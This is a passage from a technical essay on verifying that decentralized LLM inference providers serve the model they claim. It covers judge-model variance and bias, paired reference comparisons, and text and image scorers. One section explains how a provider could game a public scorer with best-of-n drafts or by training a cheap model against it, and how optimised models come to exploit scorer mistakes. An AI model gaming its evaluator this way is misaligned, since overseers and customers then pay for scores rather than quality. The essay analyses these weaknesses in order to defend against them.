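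Still, most of the noise in Kaplan's experiment came from the models being judged. For Qwen, the random error in a single rating had an SD of 0.26 points, while the difference between the ratings of two fresh answers to the same prompt had an SD of 0.94. Kaplan attributes 8% of the variance to the judge for Qwen and 12% for Llama 3.1 8B, but this counts the error in only one of the two ratings being compared. Counting both raises the judge's share to about 15% and 17%. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the checker would therefore need only about a sixth fewer answers.

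*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It collected three answers to each prompt and evaluated each answer three times. The variance between answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between evaluations, so it recommends spending money on more answers rather than more evaluations.

The sources of variance contribute in different proportions when the judges are different models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed safety ratings of answers and found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges differing more on some answers than on others. These findings are compatible with Kaplan's, because Kaplan measured how much one judge disagrees with itself, while Messing measured how much several judges disagree with each other.

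Differences in strictness between judges are harmless if the same judges score both the provider and the trusted copy, since they affect both averages equally. Otherwise they can be worse than random noise, because collecting more answers doesn't average them out and only makes the checker more confident in a false alarm. In Kaplan's data, Claude Opus 5 rated Qwen's answers 0.36 points lower than Sonnet 5 did. If Sonnet had scored the trusted copy and Opus had scored the provider, an honest provider would appear to score 0.36 points below the trusted copy.

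A shared bias can also hide a substitution. Suppose every assessor uses a scorer that gives longer answers higher scores, and the substitute writes longer answers than the claimed model. The bias then raises the substitute's score and narrows the gap between the two models' scores, no matter how many assessors there are.

### Why extra assessors add so little

Honest assessors in PQML always agree because they run the same cross-encoder. Their random error $\sigma_a^2$ is zero, but they all repeat the cross-encoder's mistakes, so thirty honest assessors measure quality no better than one. Zhang and colleagues expect a larger $k$ to make the assessment "more reliable and stable", but it can only help by letting honest assessors outvote those who did not run the cross-encoder.

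Different judge models can correct each other's mistakes, provided that they don't make the same ones. Suppose $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\,r\bigr)$$

Independent judges would bring the variance down to $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The panel is therefore worth as much as this many independent judges:

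$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Nine judges with $r = 0.5$ count as $9/5 = 1.8$ independent judges. Adding more judges to the network never raises the effective number above $1/r$, which is 2 here. With $r = 1$, as in PQML, any number of honest judges counts as one.

Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

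Choosing judges from different companies did not solve this in Kohli's test. Two models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than two from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

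Kohli's judges sorted sentences into categories or picked the better of two answers. Judges' errors may be less correlated when they give numerical scores to long texts, but a network shouldn't assume so. The first five judges already provided 90% of the panel's effective votes, so a network that could pay nine judges would learn more by paying three to score three times as many answers.

### Comparing with a reference model on the same queries

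The noise from query difficulty is easier to remove. The checker can send each of the provider's queries to a reference model, a trusted copy of the claimed model, instead of relying on an old average for that model. It then scores both answers to each query and subtracts one score from the other. If a medical note is hard to summarise, both summaries will probably score lower, so the difficulty cancels out.

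Comparing the provider's scores with the reference model's also keeps an honest provider from looking worse when customers ask harder questions, because both sets of scores fall together.

For these paired differences, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_a + z_b)^2\,s_d^2}{\Delta^2}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2c\,s_1 s_2$$

where $s_d$ is the SD of the differences and $c$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same queries. Zhang and colleagues do not report $c$. If it were 0.5, telling GPT-4 from Llama would take about 190 queries instead of 370. In one of Miller's examples, two equally variable sets of scores also correlate at 0.5, and Miller puts the saving at a third. That appears to be a slip, since the figures in the example give a saving of half.

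Pairing does not remove the luck in individual answers, but a checker can reduce it by collecting several answers to each query. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that luck usually contributes more noise than variation in difficulty once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison counts as statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and also collecting many answers per task reduces it to between 2 and 4.

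Wang also gives a rule of thumb for pass/fail tests. With one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference is about $p(1-p)$, half of what it would be without pairing. For Astra and Sol, this lowers the number of queries needed from 1,200 to about 580.

Kaplan used a stronger version of the design, with two reference answers for each prompt. A modified model's score is its rating minus the average of the two reference ratings, so one unusually good or bad reference answer affects the result less. Comparing the two reference answers also checks the method, because they come from the same model and their true gap is zero. Kaplan measured a gap of 0.05 points, well within the margin of error.

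Applying the paired formula to Kaplan's results shows how much detection depends on the substitute. The 3-bit copy of Qwen lost 0.70 points on average, with an SD of 1.14, so 17 queries would be enough to detect it. The 3-bit copy of Llama lost 1.84 points and would take about 6, although the formula is only approximate for such small samples. The 4-bit copy of Llama lost 0.10 points and would take about 720. The 4-bit copy of Qwen scored 0.01 points higher than the original, so there was no loss to detect.

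The drawback is that the checker has to run the claimed model, which PoQ was meant to avoid. It can reduce this work by checking only a random sample of queries, and it can reuse questions customers have already asked, so it doesn't have to send the provider anything unusual. For an open model, the checker can run its own copy. For a closed model like Astra, it would have to buy the reference answers from OpenAI or another seller it trusts. In either case, the checker needs to use the settings the provider advertised.

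Artificial Analysis does this for open models, comparing endpoints with copies it hosts itself. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 10 to 25 answers per question on a test of long documents. The average margin of error fell from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The extra answers alone would have reduced it to about ±3.0 at best, and the rest of the improvement may come from two corrected answer keys and a better grader.

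### False alarms from repeated tests

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test of a single provider. Artificial Analysis tested 103 endpoints and found that 24 scored statistically below the reference. If every endpoint had been sound, chance would have produced perhaps three to five such results, so most of the 24 probably have a real problem. But the results don't show which are false alarms, and a network that cut the pay of all 24 would probably punish a few honest providers.

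A checker can guard against this by dividing the 5% among all the tests. With 103 endpoints, each test then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% and needs nearly three times as many answers to keep the same power. When *evalci* (2026) applied a correction like this to a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer statistically significant.

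The 5% false-alarm rate is also wrong if the checker underestimates the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. A checker that underestimated the noise by this much would set its threshold too low, and its real false-alarm rate would be between 16% and 26%.

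Testing one provider repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a checker tests a fresh batch of answers every day at the 5% level, an honest provider has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm within ten days and a 79% chance within thirty. The risk grows more slowly if the checker adds each batch to the earlier ones and retests the whole collection, because successive results share most of their data. It then reaches about 8% after two equally spaced tests, 13% after five and 17% after ten.

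This temptation is hard to avoid in PoQ because scores arrive with every query, and a network can update a provider's average each time. If the network applied the ordinary 5% threshold after every update and never stopped, it would eventually flag every honest provider. It can instead fix the number of tests in advance and use a stricter threshold for each, or use a test that remains valid no matter when the network stops testing.

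## Choosing a quality measure for text

The score gap between two models depends as much on the quality measure as on the models. In the PQML test, GPT-4 and Mixtral were 0.30 points apart when a cross-encoder scored their answers and 2.27 points apart when GPT-4 did. A network that chooses a poor measure may need far more answers than it expects to detect a substituted model, and it may even pay more for worse answers.

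### Measures that compare two texts

The oldest measures count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. A common one, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "Patient is not allergic to penicillin". An answer that leaves out "not" has perfect precision and a recall of 5/6, so its F1 is 0.91. The correct answer "No known penicillin allergy" shares only one word with the reference and has an F1 of 0.20.

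F1, which measures word overlap, works acceptably for short factual answers that have one natural wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes such measures as ineffective for open-ended questions. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, rejects them because two sound analyses of a case can use very different words.

Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The measure encodes the reference and the answer separately, as vectors $u$ and $v$, and returns the cosine of the angle between them:

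$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

"No known penicillin allergy" should now score well. But one vector represents the whole text, so a wrong dose or a missing "not" in a long summary may hardly change it.

A cross-encoder processes the two texts together and outputs a score for the property it was trained to predict. PQML's scorer was trained to predict relevance to a search query, and others were trained to predict entailment, meaning whether one sentence follows from another. Neither property is the same as quality. For example, an answer that recommends penicillin to an allergic patient is dangerous but still highly relevant to a question about penicillin.

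### DGrid AI's tests of small scorers

DGrid AI, the company behind the DGrid gateway, has tested these measures in a series of papers. In December 2025, *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* used 200 questions from SQuAD and 200 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with human-written highlights. Five models with 1.1 to 3.8 billion parameters answered every item, giving 2,000 answers. Three small scorers compared the answers with the references, and the study calculated how closely their scores correlated with F1. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

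*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) reports a similar test with two more embedding models.

| Scorer | Trained to judge | December | January | January, questions | January, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding model | Similarity of meaning | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| MiniLM cross-encoder | Relevance to a search | -0.24 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
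| DeBERTa cross-encoder | Entailment | -0.04 | -0.49 | -0.64 | 0.07 |

The embedding models did best in both tests, but the cross-encoders were erratic. MiniLM's correlation changed sign between December and January, though the tests had nearly the same design. One difference was that the five models sampled their words at random in December and always chose the most likely word in January. If that difference reversed the result, the two tests are weak evidence of how MiniLM would perform on a live network's traffic.

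With a correlation of -0.49, an answer whose F1 is one standard deviation higher gets a score about half a standard deviation lower on average. If the network pays by that score, a provider can earn more by giving worse answers, and it also saves computation if a cheaper model writes them. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned scorer can invert incentives. A test that looks for low scores would also tend to flag the better model. Reversing the score wouldn't fix either problem, because DeBERTa's correlation was slightly positive on summaries.

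Combining several scorers limits the influence of a bad one if most of them work. When Tian and colleagues averaged all five, the result had a correlation of 0.58 with F1. The median had a correlation of 0.75 because DeBERTa's scores had little effect on it, but it still did no better than the best embedding model alone.

DGrid AI's March 2026 study, *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, shows that adding signals can make a score worse. Its composite included embedding similarity and two priors, which are scores assigned to a model in advance for its general reputation and its value for money. The composite correlated with F1 at 0.51, below the best single scorer's 0.75. Two other parts, fit to the query (-0.44) and agreement between scorers (-0.38), correlated negatively with F1. Removing both raised the composite's correlation to 0.76, but they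 were chosen for removal using correlations measured on the same answers, so the lead of less than 0.01 over the best single scorer means little.

The priors are a bigger problem for detecting substitution. Removing them lowers the original composite's correlation from 0.51 to 0.34, but they are based on the model's name, and in a live network, the provider supplies that name. A provider that claimed to run a highly rated model would get the bonus for that model's reputation whatever it actually ran.

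### A doubtful yardstick

All these correlations use F1 as the true measure of quality, and the December study gives good reason to doubt that it is. On a ten-point scale, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored about 2.1 by F1, while Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, scored less than 1.7. A provider that sold Phi-3-mini and secretly ran TinyLlama would therefore get a higher F1 score than an honest one. When GPT-4o-mini judged a sample of the same models' answers, it ranked them the other way, with TinyLlama at about 7.4 and Phi-3-mini between 7.6 and 8.6.

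This is probably because F1 penalizes full sentences. If the reference answer is "carbon dioxide", then "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps as bubbles" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.2 (SQuAD's scoring ignores "the"), so its F1 is 0.33. The wrong answer "carbon monoxide" gets 0.50. A model that explains its answers can therefore score lower than one that gives wrong two-word answers.

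The embedding model's December correlation was 0.66 with F1 but only 0.29 with GPT-4o-mini's scores. Embedding similarity and F1 both measure closeness to the same reference text, so part of their agreement may come from peculiarities of that text. GPT-4o-mini's scores can also be wrong, so given this disagreement, the tests cannot establish which scorer is best. The tests still give a reason to avoid the two cross-encoders, whose December correlations with GPT-4o-mini were 0.03 and -0.17.

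### Scoring without a reference answer

F1 and the scorers in these tests all need a reference answer, which a live network rarely has. Customers ask questions because they don't have the answers, and if the network already had a good summary of a patient's notes, it could deliver that summary.

PQML's cross-encoder avoids the problem by comparing the answer with the query instead. *PoQ-Judge*, which DGrid AI published in June 2026, included a similar measure of relevance to the query, which had a correlation of -0.36 with F1. The small judges trained in the study to work without references did better.

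The study trained three judges. The smallest, TextCNN, has about 10 million parameters and looks for patterns in runs of two to five words. The other two, MiniLM (22 million) and DeBERTa (184 million), are cross-encoders. All three trained first on 45,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, that GPT-4 had scored, and then on 1,400 answers to SQuAD and CNN/DailyMail items that GPT-4o-mini had scored without references. The study set aside 300 answers for the final test and compared the judges' scores with F1.

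| Judge | Time per answer | All 300 answers | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 1 ms | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| MiniLM | 13 ms | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| DeBERTa | 15 ms | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

The trained judge, DeBERTa, reaches 0.747, compared with 0.647 for the best scorer with access to the references. Their confidence intervals overlap, at 0.663 to 0.816 for DeBERTa and 0.578 to 0.711 for the other scorer, although *PoQ-Judge* states that they do not. DeBERTa may well be better, but 300 answers are not enough to be sure.

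The result corrects DGrid AI's December conclusion that the cross-encoders failed partly because of their architecture. A DeBERTa cross-encoder that had not been trained for the task scored -0.36 on the same 300 answers, so the training seems to have been the main problem.

The test may also have been too easy, because the judges had probably seen many of the test questions during training, with other models' answers. The training, validation and test sets total 2,000 answers, which matches five models each answering 400 questions. If the study had kept all five answers to a question in the same set, each model would have supplied exactly 60 of the 300 test answers, but the numbers range from 55 to 66.

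The important result for the hospital is the 0.20 on summaries. *PoQ-Judge* attributes it mainly to F1. That is plausible, because a judge cannot predict which words a journalist chose for the highlights. A better measure might show that the judge grades summaries well. Until someone tests that, a network would be paying for summaries based on a score with almost no demonstrated connection to their quality.

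### Why a good correlation is not enough

None of the DGrid AI studies tests whether a scorer can detect model substitution. In such a test, some providers would run a different model from the one they claimed, and the checker would count how often it caught them and how often it accused an honest provider. Correlating scores with F1 over a mixed set of answers doesn't test this, because a scorer could get a high correlation by giving low scores to blank or off-topic answers and still give two competent models the same average.

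The weaker a scorer's correlation with quality, the more answers are needed to detect a cheaper model. Suppose the claimed model's answers are better by $\delta$ standard deviations, and the scorer correlates with quality at $r$. If the scorer's errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer, the two models' average scores will differ by about $r\delta$ standard deviations. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of this gap, so it is $1/r^2$ times the number needed with a perfect measure. That factor is about 1.5 for DeBERTa on questions and 25 on summaries.

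A scorer's errors often depend on which model wrote the answer. The gap between two models' scores can then be larger or smaller than the real difference in quality, or the worse model can score higher.

### Large judge models and their biases

A large judge model needs no special training. The assessor gives it the query, the answer and instructions, and it returns a score, often with a written reason. It can follow an argument, recognise a paraphrase and score almost any kind of text. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the evaluators agreed with each other.

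Judge models score less precisely than their scales allow. The same paper describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 but distinguished only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A provider could swap a very good model for a fairly good one, and its answers could still score in the top group.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges also tend to give longer answers higher scores. A provider that charges per token could therefore pad its answers to raise both its revenue and its score. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also lists a concreteness bias, in which judges prefer answers with specific numbers and technical terms even when those answers are worse. A judge with this bias might mistake an invented dose in a medical summary for useful detail.

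Polished style can hide serious mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. On average, less than 40% of their legal reasoning was accurate. The automated examiner overvalued style and length, and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as nearly passing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a bias correction tuned for one company's models may not work for another's, because the preference for length varies between model families.

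Judges also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) pick the better of two answers, with no model judging its own text. They compared different judges on the same answers, because a judge may pick its own family more often simply because that family's answers are better. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge but 54.4% from the other three. All four families received more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

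Familiarity may explain part of the judges' bias toward text from their own model family. Judges assigned this text about twice the probability per token that they assigned to other text, and the bias shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference. The researchers do not claim that familiarity causes the bias.

When the substitute comes from a different model family, the choice of judge can hide or exaggerate the difference in quality. If a provider sells Llama and serves Qwen, a Qwen judge will score the substitute too high and a Llama judge will score it too low. The bias should matter less when a small Llama replaces a large one, since a Llama judge would favour both.

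When a judge compares the provider's answer with a reference model's, its choice can also depend on the order in which it sees them. In 55.4% of Awuni and colleagues' comparisons, swapping the two answers changed the winner. A checker can run each comparison in both orders and average the results, but every reversal then becomes a tie, and any real preference in that pair is lost.

Judges that score one answer at a time don't have this problem, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* points out that their scores shift more when the judge changes, so a network that upgrades its judge has to measure the claimed model's average score again.

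Kohli found that judges on a panel often share their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports on 84 cases in which a cheap specialised judge was confidently wrong. The median of three large language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of them. Paying for bigger judges may therefore not fix a cheap judge's worst errors.

*GPBam* includes a safeguard that PoQ networks could copy. For each legal case, its judges also grade the correct solution, the correct solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives the different case's solution a high score is rewarding fluent legal writing regardless of content, and one that gives the repeated facts a high score is rewarding relevance alone. A search cross-encoder would probably score the repeated facts too highly, because an answer that repeats the question is easily relevant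 to it.

### Weak judges and strong models

PoQ saves computation only if a fairly small model can score a large model's answers. Scoring an answer is often easier than producing one, but it is much harder when the scoring model doesn't know the correct answer.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested language models as judges on 1,200 answers to mathematics, reasoning and finance questions, which human analysts had marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts was 0.46 on questions it could answer itself, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.21 on questions it got wrong. Giving it a human-written reference answer raised the lower figure to 0.67. Its own reference answers hardly helped, since they were wrong. Agreement for Phi 4, a smaller model, rose from 0.07 without a reference to 0.57 with a human-written one.

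A small judge is most reliable on questions it can answer, but a substitute model of similar ability can answer most of those too, so scores on them are little help in detecting substitution. The expensive model's advantage is mainly on harder questions, where the small judge's scores are close to guesswork. Krumdick and colleagues expect a weak judge's scores to become less informative as the model being judged becomes more capable relative to the judge. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *JudgeBench* that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges.

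The problem is less serious when the substitute model fails in obvious ways. A judge without medical knowledge can still detect that a summary repeats itself or stops halfway. Some scoring errors are also tolerable, because detection depends on average scores. But cheap models now rarely fail so obviously, and averaging doesn't help if the judge scores wrong answers as highly as right ones.

Reference answers help a lot where they exist. When Krumdick and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B human-written references, its agreement with the analysts across all the questions rose from 0.42 to 0.78. The reference has to be right, though, and the judge has to use it. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 GPT-4 reference answers in a popular benchmark were wrong or inconsistent. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that even strong judges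 often relied on their own knowledge rather than the reference they were given.

Small trained judges can also become less accurate when they score answers from newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, 2026) trained judges on pairs of right and wrong answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On Olympiad-style mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points in all nine combinations of judge and training method. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, which makes the probable overlap in *PoQ-Judge* more worrying.

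*PoQ-Judge* fine-tuned its judges on answers from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, so they would need retraining before a network could use them to tell two frontier models apart. They may also need separate training for each kind of work, since *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that specialised judges are unsuitable outside their specialism. Training can also make a very small judge worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that fine-tuning improved most judges, including one with 7 billion parameters, but worsened the 3-billion-parameter version of the same judge.

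### Checks that run the answer

For some tasks, the network can score answers without using a model as a judge. It can run unit tests on a program to check whether given inputs produce the correct outputs, compare the final number in a mathematics answer with an answer key, or confirm that a data file has the right format.

An executable check runs a test on an answer and usually returns only pass or fail. It doesn't favor long answers or a particular model family, and different assessors should get the same result. But tests don't cover every aspect of quality, so code can pass them all and still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain. Two models that pass get the same score, so tests that are easy for both can't detect a substitution. Somebody also has to write the tests, which isn't possible for most of what people ask a language model.

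### Picking the best of several cheap drafts

In the cases so far, the provider submitted the first answer its model wrote. But PQML's scorer is a model anyone can download, so a provider could generate several drafts with a cheap model, score them all and submit the best.

Let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation of the scores that one model gets for repeated answers to the same query. If the scores are roughly normal, picking the best of $m$ drafts raises the average score by

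$$\text{gain} = e_m\,\sigma_w$$

where $e_m$ is the expected largest value among $m$ random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Zhang and colleagues did not measure $\sigma_w$. Mixtral's scores had a standard deviation of 0.47 across different queries, so suppose that repeated answers to one query vary half as much, by 0.235.

| Drafts | $e_m$ | Gain in score | Pays if a draft costs less than |
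|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 1/2 of the claimed model's answer |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.24 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.33 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.42 | 1/16 |

Selecting from eight drafts raises Mixtral's average from 7.59 to 7.92, just above GPT-4's 7.89, so the network would pay the provider slightly more than for running GPT-4. The spread of scores would not reveal the substitution either, because selection would narrow Mixtral's standard deviation from 0.47 to about 0.43, closer to GPT-4's 0.40.

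At Anthropic's list prices for output tokens, a relay selling Fable 5.2 could buy seven Haiku 4.5 drafts per answer and still make $5 per million tokens delivered. With GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, it could afford three drafts. Scoring the drafts costs almost nothing, for the same reason that PoQ is cheap to run.

Choosing the highest-scoring of eight drafts could benefit the customer, as a supporter of PoQ might argue, but the size of the benefit depends on the scorer. If a scorer's correlation with quality, $r$, also holds among drafts of the same answer, a gain of 1.42 standard deviations in score brings a gain of $1.42\,r$ standard deviations in quality. That is nearly 1.2 standard deviations at $r = 0.83$, but less than 0.3 at $r = 0.20$. With a negative correlation, the provider would tend to select its worse drafts.

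Selecting from eight drafts is also a mild form of optimisation. A provider could go further and train its cheap model to get high scores, paying once for the training instead of paying for extra drafts on every query. Research on training models against learned scorers has commonly found that the score and the real quality rise together at first. With more optimisation, the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls, because the model increasingly exploits the scorer's mistakes. DGrid AI's *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* warns that providers may "optimize toward the evaluator rather than the user", but none of its experiments include providers that can do this. *PoQ-Judge* lists answers designed to inflate scores as a subject for future work.

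The network could keep the scorer secret. This is difficult in PQML, where the assessors are strangers who run the scorer on their own machines, and a provider could join as one of them. Secrecy also conflicts with Gensyn's kind of checking, which requires that others be able to repeat the run. Even if the scorer stayed secret, a provider would gradually learn about it from the payments it receives.

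Rotating the scorer is more practical. The network could keep a pool of scorers and draw one at random after the provider submits its answer. The provider can then select drafts only by guessing which scorer will be drawn. If two scorers' scores for drafts of the same answer correlate at 0.5 and have equal variance, choosing the best of eight drafts by one scorer raises the other's score by about 0.17 points instead of 0.33. In the Mixtral example, the smaller gain would no longer close the gap. The protection is weaker if the scorers share their mistakes, as judge models often do. For a fair comparison, the same scorer must also score the claimed model's answers.

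Executable checks resist selection best. If a provider generates eight programs and submits one that passes the tests, the customer still gets a program that passes. But the network should keep some tests hidden, so that a program cannot pass by handling only the published cases. For the hospital's summaries, the closest equivalent would be a list of facts that every good summary of a patient's notes must contain. Somebody with medical training would have to write each list, which would cost about as much as writing the reference answers that live networks lack.

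## What scoring images requires

Zhang and colleagues meant PoQ to cover every kind of generative model, but PQML scores only text. They noted that image quality is very different from the quality of a chatbot's reply and left the image scorer to future work.

PQML's cross-encoder takes two texts as input, so it cannot score a picture. A network could have another model describe the picture and then score the description, but descriptions tend to leave out blur, odd shadows and extra fingers.

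A prompt specifies very little of an image. For example, "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" leaves open the street, the light, the camera angle and the kind of bicycle. Two excellent images for the same prompt may have almost no matching pixels, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison with a reference image would give good images low scores.

Fidelity to the prompt, realism and appeal are separate qualities. A picture of a green bicycle can be beautiful and realistic but still wrong if the prompt asked for a red one. A picture with the right colours may be unrealistic because the bicycle's front wheel melts into a door. A picture that is faithful and realistic can still be dull.

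### Checking an image against its prompt

The cheapest measure of fidelity relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. It is an embedding model for both images and texts, so a picture and a matching caption get similar vectors. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used this to score image captions, and developers now apply the same measure to generated images. The scorer shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, computes the image's vector $v$ and the prompt's vector $c$, and returns

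$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = w \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

Hessel and colleagues set $w = 2.5$ to stretch the cosines they observed, which ran from about 0 to 0.4, over the range from 0 to 1. Many later papers leave the factor out. The measure needs no reference image, and it takes little enough computation for PoQ: a consumer graphics card scored about 4,000 pairs a minute.

CLIP is less good at spotting mistakes. When Hessel and colleagues replaced one noun in a caption with a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the true caption scored higher 87% of the time. If the prompt asked for a red bicycle against a blue door, a picture with the colors swapped would probably be harder to catch, because every word of the prompt would still match something in it. The ranking can also depend on which version of CLIP the assessors run. In an example from *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching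 Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025), the caption describes zebras grazing in the grass, but OpenAI's versions gave a higher score to a picture with green land and no grass.

A more demanding check splits the prompt into questions, such as whether there is a bicycle, whether it is red, and whether it leans against a door. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of requirements the picture meets. DPG-Bench, which Wu, Kolkin and colleagues (2026) used to test fast image models in *L2P-DMD*, does this for long prompts. It also tracks which questions depend on others, so a picture without a bicycle gets no credit for the bicycle's colour. GenEval instead uses an object detector to check prompts about specific objects, according to *SD3.5-Flash* (2025).

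These checks can score a single image and show what is wrong with it, but they need new questions for every prompt. On a live network, another model would write those questions, and all the assessors would share its mistakes. The checks also don't measure visual appeal, so a crude drawing of a red bicycle and a blue door could get full marks.

### Models trained on human choices

Preference models try to predict which picture people would like better. Their developers collect pairs of images for the same prompt, ask people to choose, and train a model to give the chosen image the higher score. A common way to connect the scores to the choices is

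$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two images' scores. Once trained, the model needs only one image and its prompt.

ImageReward adds a small network to BLIP, an existing model of images and text. PickScore adapts a version of CLIP using more than 500,000 of people's choices between images, according to *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025). HPSv2 was trained on 798,000 such choices, according to *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025). Its 2025 successor, HPSv3, uses a full vision-language model. *HPSv3++* (2026) introduces a newer version and tests it with 12 people, who compared pictures from two copies of the model Qwen-Image, one trained to score well on HPSv3 and the other on HPSv3++. They chose the HPSv3++ copy's picture 77.5% of the time.

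A single score for fidelity, realism and appeal is convenient for setting a payment, but it depends heavily on the scorer. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) measured SDXL, an open model from 2023, and two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev.

| Model | GenEval | Text in images | CLIPScore | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.287 | 0.76 | 0.280 |
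| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.289 | 0.96 | 0.288 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.295 | 0.96 | 0.274 |

A provider that sold FLUX.1-dev but secretly ran SDXL would get a higher HPSv2.1 score than an honest provider. Testing whether the model can write legible words in a picture would quickly reveal the substitution.

The small differences in the CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 columns don't by themselves prevent detection. *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment* (2024) points out that HPS averages barely differ even between generations of models. But a gap of 0.008 is still easy to detect if the scores of individual images hardly vary.

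Providers can optimise for a public image scorer, as they can for a text scorer. Rotating scorers may help less for images, because image preference models tend to agree. When *MEND* (2026) trained the fast model Z-Image-Turbo on PickScore alone, the model's average ImageReward score rose from 0.97 to 1.22 and its HPSv3 score from 6.27 to 7.85.

### Distances between collections

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how closely a whole collection of generated images resembles a collection of real ones. Inception-v3, an older image classifier, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The checker computes the mean $\mu_r$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$ of these numbers for the real images, does the same for the generated ones ($\mu_g$, $\Sigma_g$), and combines them:

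$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

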